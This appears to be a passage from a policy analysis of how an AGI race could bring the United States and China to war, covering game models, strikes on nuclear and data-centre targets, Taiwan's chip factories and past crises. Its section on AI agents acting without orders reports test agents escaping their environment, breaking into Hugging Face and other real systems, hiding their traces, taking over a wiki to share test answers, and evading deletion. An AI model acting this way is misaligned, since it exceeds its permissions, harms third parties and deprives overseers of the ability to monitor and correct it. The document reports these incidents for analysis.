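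Protection is the approach with the most support at RAND. Burdette and Demelash suggest that if AGI depends on very large data centres, governments should invest in dispersed, hardened and redundant ones, so that no single site is vital. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy centred on resilience. They want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and by developing counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They don't aim to win the race or slow it. Their strategy is inspired by how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

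Hardened data centres would weaken the threat behind MAIM, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on the "relative ease of sabotaging" an AI project to discourage bids for dominance. Building them could also alarm a rival, and one already considering an attack might prefer to act before they are finished. Resilience is probably the safer choice once both countries have it, but a government has to get through the construction period first.

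Patell and Guest focus on why a country that expects to gain a decisive advantage would struggle to reassure its rivals. Governments often make promises believable by accepting a penalty for breaking them, for example by staking their reputation in public. The penalty has to be larger than what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise. If an American president thought world dominance was worth $50 trillion, a $1 trillion penalty would not stop the president from making a promise, waiting for AGI and then breaking it. Money might also be worth much less after AGI had made the country richer. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country seemed to benefit.

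Chinese leaders might also not be reassured even if they believe the current American government is sincere, because elections change who holds power and power may change those who hold it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. One answer is to make abuse impossible, or nearly so, before the advantage arrives. Besides rules written into the AI itself, like the one Delaney suggests, Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would keep AI from having certain capabilities.

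They conclude that a credible promise is hard to make if everyone is certain that only the United States will get such an advantage, and much easier if its rivals are uncertain. A rival that expects to catch up eventually needs to trust the promise for only a few years. Keeping AI in private hands would not automatically reassure rivals. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat human champions at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

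Uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger they cannot measure, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on how states might respond to a rival's AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Leaders who disagreed about whether to attack or wait would therefore have trouble proving to each other whether the danger was real.

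Instead of attacking, a country that is losing the race could steal the technology, negotiate, or make its nuclear retaliation more certain. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that is losing ground might hand some nuclear launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. That would reduce its reasons to attack but increase the danger of an accidental nuclear war. They also suggest that AGI could address the commitment problem by helping countries make binding commitments, but the fear of a rival's AGI would arise before any country had an AGI to help.

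### Game models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses at the same moment between a baseline pace and a faster pace that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI and gets a payoff A, while the other gets a payoff B from adopting the technology later. AGI developed at the faster pace is riskier for everyone.

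To illustrate the result with invented numbers, let A be 100 and B be 40. Countries that go at the same pace are equally likely to win, and a country that accelerates alone wins 80% of the time. If the winner was accelerating, both countries also lose c points from the extra risk.

- When c is 20, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 50 points each, although they would have had 70 each at the baseline pace.
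- When c is 40, a country that broke away from joint restraint would get 56 instead of 70, so restraint can last. But if both are already racing, the one that slowed down alone would drop from 30 points to 20. The race can therefore also last.

Abraham and colleagues find that this pattern holds generally. Countries race when the advantage of being first is larger than the risks they perceive, and cooperation becomes more stable, though not certain, when the risks are larger. But neither country in their model can attack the other, so it cannot show when a race would turn into a war. The model is most useful for thinking about war because it shows how much B, the value of second place, matters. If second place were worth 90 points instead of 40, the countries would have little reason to fight. The argument that AI will spread quickly to countries that did not invent it amounts to a claim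 that B is high.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to harm each other. In the simplest game, played once, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

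Surprisingly, repeated play does not help, even though countries that expect to meet again can usually punish each other for cheating, which gives them a reason to behave. A plausible explanation is that a country with a wonder weapon no longer has to worry about the next round. But the result depends on the payoffs, and Root's paper assumes some of what AI-focused analysts and China specialists disagree about, including whether AGI breakthroughs would bring such weapons. A model like this can check whether the fear of war is logically consistent, but not whether Xi or an American president sees the game the same way.

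### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

The nearest historical parallel is an attack on a rival's nuclear programme. Governments knew what an atomic bomb could do, expected it to change the balance of power, and could identify many of the buildings involved. If leaders were quick to attack over an expected shift in power, the evidence should appear in how they responded to rivals' nuclear programmes.

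The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike and preferred to let China test its bomb, which it did a month later.

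Their reasoning fits the four variables closely. They expected only a modest shift in power, because the United States had an enormous nuclear lead. They doubted that an attack would do more than delay the programme, and American intelligence about it was patchy. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, for example, but it used uranium. They feared that an attack would lead to a wider war, and they did not think a future war with China was inevitable. But they also agreed that if the United States went to war with China for some other reason, it should seriously consider striking the nuclear sites.

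The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. Washington said publicly that it could not ignore a wider war between the Soviet Union and China. Beijing took the threat seriously enough to put its armed forces on alert and move senior leaders out of the capital. It agreed to border talks in October. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was bluffing.

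The table lists some of the best-known cases in which a government attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it.

| Target | Who considered or made the attack | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | Britain, the United States and Norwegian commandos | No | Attacked, during a war |
| Soviet Union, early 1950s | United States | Yes | No attack |
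| China, 1963–64 | United States | No | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes, a few | No attack on nuclear sites |
| Iraq, 1980 | Iran | No | Attacked, during a war |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No | Attacked |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Close to having them | No attack |
| Iran, 1984–88 | Iraq | No | Attacked, during a war |
| Iraq, 1991 | United States and its allies | No | Attacked, during a war |
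| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Possibly one or two | No attack |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | No | Attacked |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | No | Attacked |

States attacked in seven of these twelve cases. The true share is lower, because secret discussions that did not lead to an attack are much harder to find than attacks. Four of the seven attacks happened during a war that had begun for other reasons, and Israel took part in the other three. None of the seven targets had nuclear weapons.

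In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically analysed attacks, and serious plans for attacks, on the nuclear programmes of states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. They found that a government was more likely to attack or consider it if it had previously fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so two of these factors apply to both, but only China is highly autocratic. If the pattern carried over to AI, an American attack on a Chinese programme would be somewhat more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies.

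Nuclear weapons are the obvious reason to expect fewer attacks over AI. The United States and China could each face nuclear retaliation for attacking the other's data centres. In that respect, the 1969 case, which did not end in an attack, is a much better guide than the 1981 one. But the table has only three cases in which the target had or might have had nuclear weapons, and none of them led to an attack. If leaders in that position attacked 20% of the time, as Ames assumes, there would be a 51% chance of seeing no attacks in three cases. At Cole's 5%, the chance would be 86%. Someone who initially thought Ames and Cole were equally likely to be right should now give Cole about a 63% chance of being right.

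That is a real but small shift. The cases are also imperfect tests of Ames's figure, which applies to leaders who already believe that losing would be decisive. The Soviet Union was far stronger than China in 1969, so its leaders had little reason to believe that. But American leaders in the early 1950s had good reason to fear the Soviet arsenal, and the Eisenhower administration still rejected preventive war as a policy in 1954. If this history led Ames to lower the 20% to 10%, the total risk in the worked example would fall from 15.4% to 12.7%.

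Nuclear weapons do not always prevent attacks. In May 2025 India bombed air bases in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, and the conflict ended within days. Leaders who wanted to believe that they could bomb a few data centres without starting a general war could cite that case. But India could hit those bases without threatening Pakistan's survival, and a country that thought AGI would be decisive would have a much stronger reason to retaliate than Pakistan had.

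Past attacks also give leaders reason to doubt that another would work. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. An attack on an AI programme might fail in the same way, by persuading the victim to spend more and hide its work better. Data centres are easier to replace than a reactor supplied by a foreign government. The people who trained a model would still know how to do it, and any copies of it kept elsewhere would survive. But a year's delay could matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons if AI were improving itself quickly at the time.

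### Data centres as targets

American experts have begun to discuss such an attack openly. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at CNAS, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which considers what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options include sabotaging the leading state's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missile and bomb attacks the "final option" and the most dangerous, though TechRadar's headline suggests he simply recommends bombing.

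Governments plan for many wars they never expect to fight, so a think tank's list of options is poor evidence that Washington would attack. The list does show that the idea has spread from AI-focused writers to people who work on Asian security. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, a practical problem that Stokes's scenario would have to overcome. The Johnson administration knew that a bomb test would settle whether China had a nuclear weapon. An American president deciding whether to attack over AGI would have to rely on intelligence about software, and a serious error could lead to nuclear war.

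The Chinese reaction was angry. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas could enter American policy because CNAS has close ties to officials. The editorial treated the report as an extreme form of American efforts to contain Chinese technology. It did not argue that AGI would decide the rivalry, or that China should consider striking American data centres.

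Even so, the episode could raise the risk through the fourth variable in the framework, a leader's estimate of how likely the rival is to abuse a lead. A Chinese leader who reads that Americans are weighing strikes on Chinese computers has reason to raise that estimate. In the invented example, a leader who believed that AGI was decisive but put the chance of abuse at 20% would not attack. The same leader would attack once the estimate rose above a third. An editorial in a state newspaper does not show that any Chinese leader is near that point. But American planners can't count on keeping such discussions private, and the harm from holding them in public is easy to overlook.

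Data centres have already been attacked in a war. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings and disrupting cloud services in the region, according to Jabbour's World Economic Forum article *When data centres become targets*. TechRadar says the attacks also knocked some American military capabilities offline, but gives no details. The strikes showed that fairly cheap weapons can disrupt large commercial computing sites, and that a government at war may regard them as legitimate targets.

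Iran's attacks are weak evidence that China or the United States would attack the other to stop AGI. Iran was already at war with the United States, the two countries it hit have no nuclear weapons, and the sites sold ordinary cloud services. Iran was trying to hurt its enemies and their partners, and nothing in the reports suggests that it was trying to prevent a breakthrough in AI.

The strikes are better evidence about a war over Taiwan, in which Delaney already thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. They resemble the four wartime attacks on nuclear programmes. They also fit the view Johnson's advisers agreed on in 1964, that the time to consider hitting China's nuclear sites would be during a war begun for another reason. Leaders would have much less to lose by striking data centres once the two countries were already fighting, though such strikes could make the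 war harder to end.

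## Which AI developments could set off a crisis?

A war involving AI could start without a decision to attack a rival's laboratories. *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines several other ways it could start and concludes that a war is unlikely. The best-known route is a sudden shift in power that could lead to a preventive war.

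Most scenarios in which AI leads to war have the same weak point. AI can change what leaders fear or how strong they think they are, but someone still has to choose to fight a country with nuclear weapons. The table lists three scenarios that writers on AI and war often discuss.

| Route | What would happen first | Who would notice | Why it might stop short of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys jobs, and a government looks for an enemy abroad | Layoffs and protests | Everyone, over months or years | Leaders have cheaper distractions, and a costly war would make people angrier |
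| Machines replace soldiers, so war looks cheap | A government uses force more often against weak opponents | Neighbours and foreign armed forces | Robots can't protect a country's cities from nuclear retaliation |
| AI advisers overrate their own side's chances | A leader receives a confident forecast of victory | Perhaps only a few officials | Other advisers may object, and the rival can issue warnings |

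The third is probably the most worrying, because outsiders would see so little of it. But a crisis takes much less than a war. It begins when at least one government thinks fighting has become a real possibility, and AI could cause that without anyone intending it.

### Chips as a reason to attack Taiwan

The AI-focused and specialist accounts of war overlap most on Taiwan's chip factories. American firms such as Nvidia design nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. Many people have thought that this acts as a "silicon shield" for Taiwan, because an attack would cut off chips that China needs too.

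In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that the shield is weakening. American export controls have already cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, they point out, so China has less to lose if the factories stop. The United States still depends on those factories for its lead in AI. If Chinese leaders came to fear that this lead would soon be insurmountable, an attack on Taiwan could serve two aims, unification and slowing American AI.

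By this argument, Beijing also has a reason to act soon. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but it still has to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable processor. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until then, China could do a lot of damage to American AI by closing Taiwan's chip factories, and it could do less damage that way later.

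They don't predict an attack. They think politics will remain the main influence on China's decisions about Taiwan, and they list several reasons Xi might wait, including a fragile economy, doubts about the PLA's readiness and the possibility that he thinks talk of AGI is hype. They argue that AI could add a motive to a dispute that is already dangerous, and a China specialist can accept that without expecting AGI soon.

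Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* reports that Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a 2025 congressional hearing that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression". The article suggests that Beijing might accept a depression if China came out of it far stronger. This is speculation, and it is hard to reconcile with the Party's fear of unrest. A depression would badly hurt China's export-heavy economy, while the gains from AI would be uncertain and take years to arrive.

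### Seizing the factories and closing them

China probably could not capture Taiwan's chip factories and keep them running. The factories rely on foreign materials, software and machines, including lithography equipment that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would almost certainly stop supplying them. Many engineers would try to leave, and fighting, power cuts or sabotage could ruin the equipment. Invading Taiwan would therefore be an unwise way for a Chinese leader to get its chips.

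Denying the chips to the United States would be much easier, since China would only have to stop production or exports. The silicon shield looks weakest against this kind of attack, but the effects would be slow, because American companies would keep the chips they already had.

In an example with invented figures, American companies own 20 units of computing power and add 10 a year, 9 of them from Taiwan. Chinese companies own 4 and add 2 a year, 0.5 of them from Taiwan through permitted sales or smuggling. If supply from Taiwan stopped, American companies would add 1 unit a year and Chinese companies 1.5, so the American lead of 16 units would shrink by 0.5 a year, ignoring chips that wear out.

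| | American stock | Chinese stock | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 4 | 5 to 1 |
| After three years of peace | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| One year after the factories close | 21 | 5.5 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Three years after the factories close | 23 | 8.5 | 2.7 to 1 |

Closing Taiwan's chip factories would reduce the American lead, but three years later the United States would still have nearly three times as much computing power as China. If Chinese leaders thought American AGI was a year away, war over Taiwan would be a poor way to stop it. War would work much better against AGI that was ten years away, but leaders are unlikely to start one over something so distant. An attack over chips would therefore do the least to stop AGI when Chinese leaders feared it most, which is a good reason to think chips alone would not cause a war.

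A crisis over chips would more likely begin with pressure on trade than with an amphibious landing. Chips are light and valuable, so most leave Taiwan by air, and coast guard inspections at sea would hardly affect them. To disrupt the trade, China would have to interfere with cargo flights, which is a more serious step than stopping a ship. Airlines, insurers and TSMC's customers would notice within hours. American technology companies would press Washington to act, but they would also want the flights to resume. China could interfere without firing a shot and stop at any time.

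### Whether export controls raise the incentive

American export controls give China less to lose from a war, and they preserve the American lead in AI that Chinese leaders might come to fear. Some evidence suggests that the controls work. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked computing power, and that the head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China's computing power was limited. They also quote David Sacks as saying that neither country can risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage in AI. A Chinese official could reasonably see the controls and that remark together as a plan to keep China behind permanently.

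However, the controls cover only the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Chinese factories still buy large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips for cars, phones and appliances, and a war would cut those off too. The controls have also loosened at times, as when the White House let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in July 2025. Beijing's own limits on imports of a better chip, the H200, suggest that it isn't desperate for American chips. The controls also push China to build its own chip industry, and the more successful that is, the less China needs to fear the American lead.

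China also has less drastic ways to hurt American technology. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which American industry needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see this as a sign that China is increasingly willing to escalate, and they warn that its economic leverage may shrink over time. But while that leverage lasts, Beijing has something to try before war, and the 2025 restrictions led to negotiations.

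The controls probably raise Beijing's incentive to attack, but only by a little unless its leaders come to believe that AI will decide the rivalry. If they did, and this made both an invasion and a blockade a quarter more likely, Cole, the China specialist, would raise his estimate of the risk of war over Taiwan from 10% to about 12.5%. But Cole sees only a 2% chance that AGI will come close within ten years and that leaders will believe it decisive, so the expected rise is about a twentieth of a percentage point. Ames, the AI-focused analyst, puts that chance at 30%, which makes the expected rise about seven-tenths of a point, so the two could disagree about whether the chip industry matters even if they agreed on everything about the industry itself.

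A larger American lead in AI gives China more reason to attack, which is the problem Katzke and Futerman see in racing to AGI. People who support export controls because they fear losing that race face the same problem.

### Theft and sabotage

China and the United States have accused each other of theft and spying for decades, and the accusations now extend to AI. In September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale "distillation", or training a model on a better model's answers. The agencies said the companies had done this since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Beijing called the accusations unfounded. Trump and Xi still met later that month.

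A more serious case followed in December. The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Artex can automate attacks and hit many organisations in quick succession, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China's embassy denied the claim. The senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee called on the administration to rebuild its depleted cyber defence agency but did not call for retaliation.

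Governments tolerate a lot of espionage because they all practise it. Stealing an advanced AI model would matter more than stealing most secrets, because the thief could use it immediately. Security at American companies may not be good enough to prevent such a theft. The Straits Times cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems.

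If China stole a US company's AI model, the company's security staff would probably be the first to notice, perhaps weeks later, if anyone noticed at all. Washington would have lost part of its lead, but nothing would have been destroyed, and it could not take the model back by force. New sanctions or tighter chip controls would be the natural response. The theft could even lower the risk of a preventive war by narrowing the gap between the two countries.

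Sabotage of AI projects is more dangerous. The first sign might be a training run that kept failing or a model that turned out worse than expected, and engineers would suspect a bug, because bugs cause most failures. Proving that a foreign government was responsible could take months, which would give people time to calm down. But the uncertainty also makes false accusations possible, especially if a company that had promised investors a breakthrough would rather blame China than its own mistakes.

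Spying is also hard to tell from preparation for sabotage, because a hacker who can copy an AI model can often damage it too. In calm times, the victim would probably assume that the intruder was there to steal. During a standoff over Taiwan, officials who found Chinese hackers inside a power company or an AI laboratory might assume that they were preparing sabotage, and act before confirming it.

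### AI agents that break in without orders

Until 2026, governments could usually assume that a person had ordered any serious cyberattack. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have made this assumption unsafe. OpenAI researchers gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking problems, some impossible to solve. The agents got out of their test environment, communicated with each other and, in July, broke into Hugging Face. None of them alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed interest in altering their own records to hide what they had done, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

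The case prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. It found that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three real organisations, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations did not know about the breach until Anthropic told them. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites.

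These incidents did not cause an international crisis, partly because none of the known victims was the government of a rival power. Hugging Face is an American company, and Washington could question OpenAI about its agents directly. Anthropic's models got in through common weaknesses such as poor passwords. Government offices have these weaknesses too, so an agent could get into a foreign ministry's network as easily as a company's.

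### If the victim were a Chinese ministry

Suppose AI agents in an American company's hacking test broke into a Chinese ministry and copied some files. If the ministry did not notice, the company might be the first to find out, from its own records. It would then have to tell the US government, which could use the new incident channel to warn Beijing. China would be angry, but an early confession would be fairly believable, because intelligence agencies don't usually report their own break-ins to the victim.

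It would be worse if China's Ministry of State Security found the intruder first. Its investigators would see an American AI model hiding its traces and using advanced hacking techniques, which is also what they would expect to see if an American spy agency were using AI. In an article, the minister, Chen Yixin, had already named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, although he did not claim that anyone had used either against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). If Beijing then asked for an explanation, American officials might truthfully deny knowing about it because the company had not told them yet, and their denial would look like a lie once the truth came out.

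Slow disclosure of AI incidents is a problem. Between May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki and used it to share test answers and ways around restrictions, posting more than 10,000 messages. When administrators deleted pages, the agents made backups and moved elsewhere. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the Ministry of State Security complained that the companies involved noticed the activity within weeks but did not promptly disclose the details.

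The same complaint is somewhat reassuring because the ministry described the wiki takeover as a failure of AI safety and did not accuse Washington of planning it. A newspaper published by China's science ministry also reported that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI and the outside investigators published Chinese translations of their reports, so Chinese officials can read the evidence. They would now take the idea of an accidental attack more seriously than they would have a year earlier.

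An example with invented figures shows how much this could help. Chinese investigators initially think there is a 5% chance that agents acting without orders caused an intrusion and a 95% chance that an American agency was behind it. They then find chatter between agents like the messages on the German wiki, which they think is 20 times as likely if the intrusion was an accident as if it was ordered. Their estimate of the chance of an accident rises to about 51%. If they suspect that a spy agency could have faked the chatter, and so treat it as only three times as likely in an accident, their estimate rises to only about 14%. Each real accident makes later claims of an accident more believable, including false claims by spies.

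How a government responds to a crisis involving AI may depend heavily on whom it blames. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise that simulated four meetings of a president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought that if the AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible. If American officials find it this hard to agree before they know who is responsible, Chinese officials probably would too.

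Even so, a breach of a ministry would probably end in protests, sanctions and a demand for the company's records. Spies have stolen far more from both governments without starting a war. The dangerous cases are those in which AI agents cause physical harm, for example by shutting down a power grid, or break into military networks during a standoff, when Chinese officers might think an attack had already begun. Chinese AI agents could just as easily break into American systems, and US officials who suspect China of hacking the CIA would be slow to believe that nobody had ordered it.

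### A crisis that began over something else

China specialists who doubt that AI would start a war can still accept that it could worsen an existing crisis. Their usual scenarios, such as a collision at sea or a blockade, end peacefully if leaders have time to find out what happened and to talk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists several ways AI could interfere with this, including miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of "firebreaks", the points at which people can stop a conflict from escalating.

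AI would already be present in such a crisis. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan attacks, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). In a standoff over Taiwan, similar tools could give an American commander a list of Chinese missile sites within hours. Chinese officers would know this and might feel pressure to use those missiles while they still had them, even if neither side believed in AGI.

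False information could also set off a crisis. Someone, not necessarily in either government, could release a convincing fake video of a Chinese ship sinking a Taiwanese patrol boat. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI would let third parties spread deception on a large scale when policymakers were already struggling with a flood of AI-generated data. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also lists poor information and shorter decision times among the factors that could connect smaller conflicts to a war between great powers.

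Leaders might also rely too heavily on AI advice. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. But they accept that AI could be less emotional than people and make fewer errors of perception. Whether AI advice would help or harm probably depends on how much time leaders leave themselves to question it.

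Paul Scharre, a military analyst at CNAS, discussed "circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. The term comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. An exchange can stop every trader, but no one can do that to two opposing armies, so each would have to trust the other to pause. A pause would be easier to arrange in advance than during a fight.

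Cole's original table gave a 20% chance that a blockade would lead to a US–China war and a 2% chance that a deadly accident would. If AI made these crises more likely to escalate, raising the chances to 25% and 6%, the total risk of war over Taiwan would rise from 10% to about 11.7%. That increase is more than ten times the 0.1 percentage points that Cole adds for a war over AGI. The 25% and 6% are guesses, and there is little research to base better figures on. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, scholars have relied mainly on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames to explore the claim that AI destabilises crises.

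## What past US–China crises suggest about managing a new one

Cole's figures for how often a blockade or an accident would lead to war were guesses, and past crises between the two countries are the best evidence for improving them. China specialists who expect Washington and Beijing to contain a crisis over AI can point to seven serious confrontations since 1954, none of which led to a war between them. But Chinese and American troops did fight each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, after Washington dismissed Beijing's warnings.

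### Seven crises without a war

In September 1954 China began shelling islands just off its coast that Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan still held. One of them, Jinmen, lies two miles from the mainland city of Xiamen, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Taiwan Straits Crises*. In *Avoiding the Abyss*, a study for the Quincy Institute think tank, Swaine (2024) says Mao Zedong hoped to deter the United States from signing a defence treaty with Taiwan. Washington signed one that December, and in March 1955 President Eisenhower spoke publicly of using tactical nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing had no direct line, but the crisis eased in April when Premier Zhou Enlai offered talks, and their ambassadors began meeting in Geneva that August.

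China resumed heavy shelling of Jinmen in August 1958, and American warships escorted Taiwan's supply ships most of the way there. Mao wanted the tension to build enthusiasm for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of rapid industrialisation, but he took care to avoid a battle with US forces. US and Chinese ambassadors resumed talks, this time in Warsaw, and in October the bombardment died down. It continued as a ritual until 1979, with China shelling on odd-numbered days and Taiwan on even ones, according to ADST, which collects the memories of American diplomats.

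The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 began when Washington, under pressure from Congress, gave Taiwan's president a visa it had promised Beijing it would refuse. China held large exercises and fired missiles into the sea near the island after the visit, and did so again before Taiwan's first direct presidential election in March 1996. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China suspended military contacts with the United States, but senior officials who had known each other for years kept talking, and the exercises ended after the election.

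In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three Chinese journalists. Beijing at first refused to talk, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. American officials initially expressed only "regret". The crisis began to ease after President Clinton apologised on 10 and 13 May. Many Chinese people still think the bombing was deliberate.

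On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter flew too close to an American EP-3 surveillance plane and collided with it. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in the first hours, and senior people on both sides made angry public statements. China released the 24 crew members after 11 days, once Washington had said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission.

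When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China held military exercises in which it fired ballistic missiles around Taiwan, some of them over the island. It also cancelled several military dialogues with the United States. Washington kept an aircraft carrier in the region but postponed a test of a long-range missile, and the exercises ended within about a week. Chinese aircraft have routinely crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait since then.

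The 2023 crisis began when a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was spying on strategic sites, while Beijing called it a civilian airship that had gone off course, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down. Within hours, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin used a crisis line to call his Chinese counterpart, who would not take the call, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). Blinken made his trip that June, and the two presidents agreed in November to resume military talks.

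### Korea and Vietnam

In autumn 1950, as American and allied forces pushed North Korea's army back, Beijing warned them several times not to cross the 38th parallel into the North. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so Zhou Enlai gave one of the clearest warnings to the Indian ambassador, whom American officials distrusted. According to Swaine, those officials thought China was bluffing because it had too many problems at home and could not match American power. General Douglas MacArthur also disregarded intelligence that Chinese troops were massing at the border. China attacked, and before the armistice the war killed tens of thousands of Americans and well over 100,000 Chinese.

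The Korean case is frightening because Washington received accurate warnings from Beijing and didn't believe them. A hotline might not have helped much.

In Vietnam in the 1960s, the United States again fought a Communist ally of China, and a wider war was clearly possible. Beijing signalled that it wanted to avoid direct conflict but would match American escalation, and this time Washington took the warnings seriously. The two sides reached a tacit understanding that China would not send troops into the war if American forces stayed out of the North. China did send anti-aircraft units, which fired on American planes, but the two armies never fought on the ground. American leaders had evidently learned from Korea, and specialists can fairly cite this as a reason to expect better crisis management today.

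### What the governments did right and wrong

*Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) collects American and Chinese accounts of many of these events. Swaine's later chapter, *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, compares the record with eight rules of crisis management drawn up by the political scientist Iain Johnston. The rules include keeping aims limited, escalating slowly, avoiding ultimatums, leaving the other side a way to back down and maintaining direct communication.

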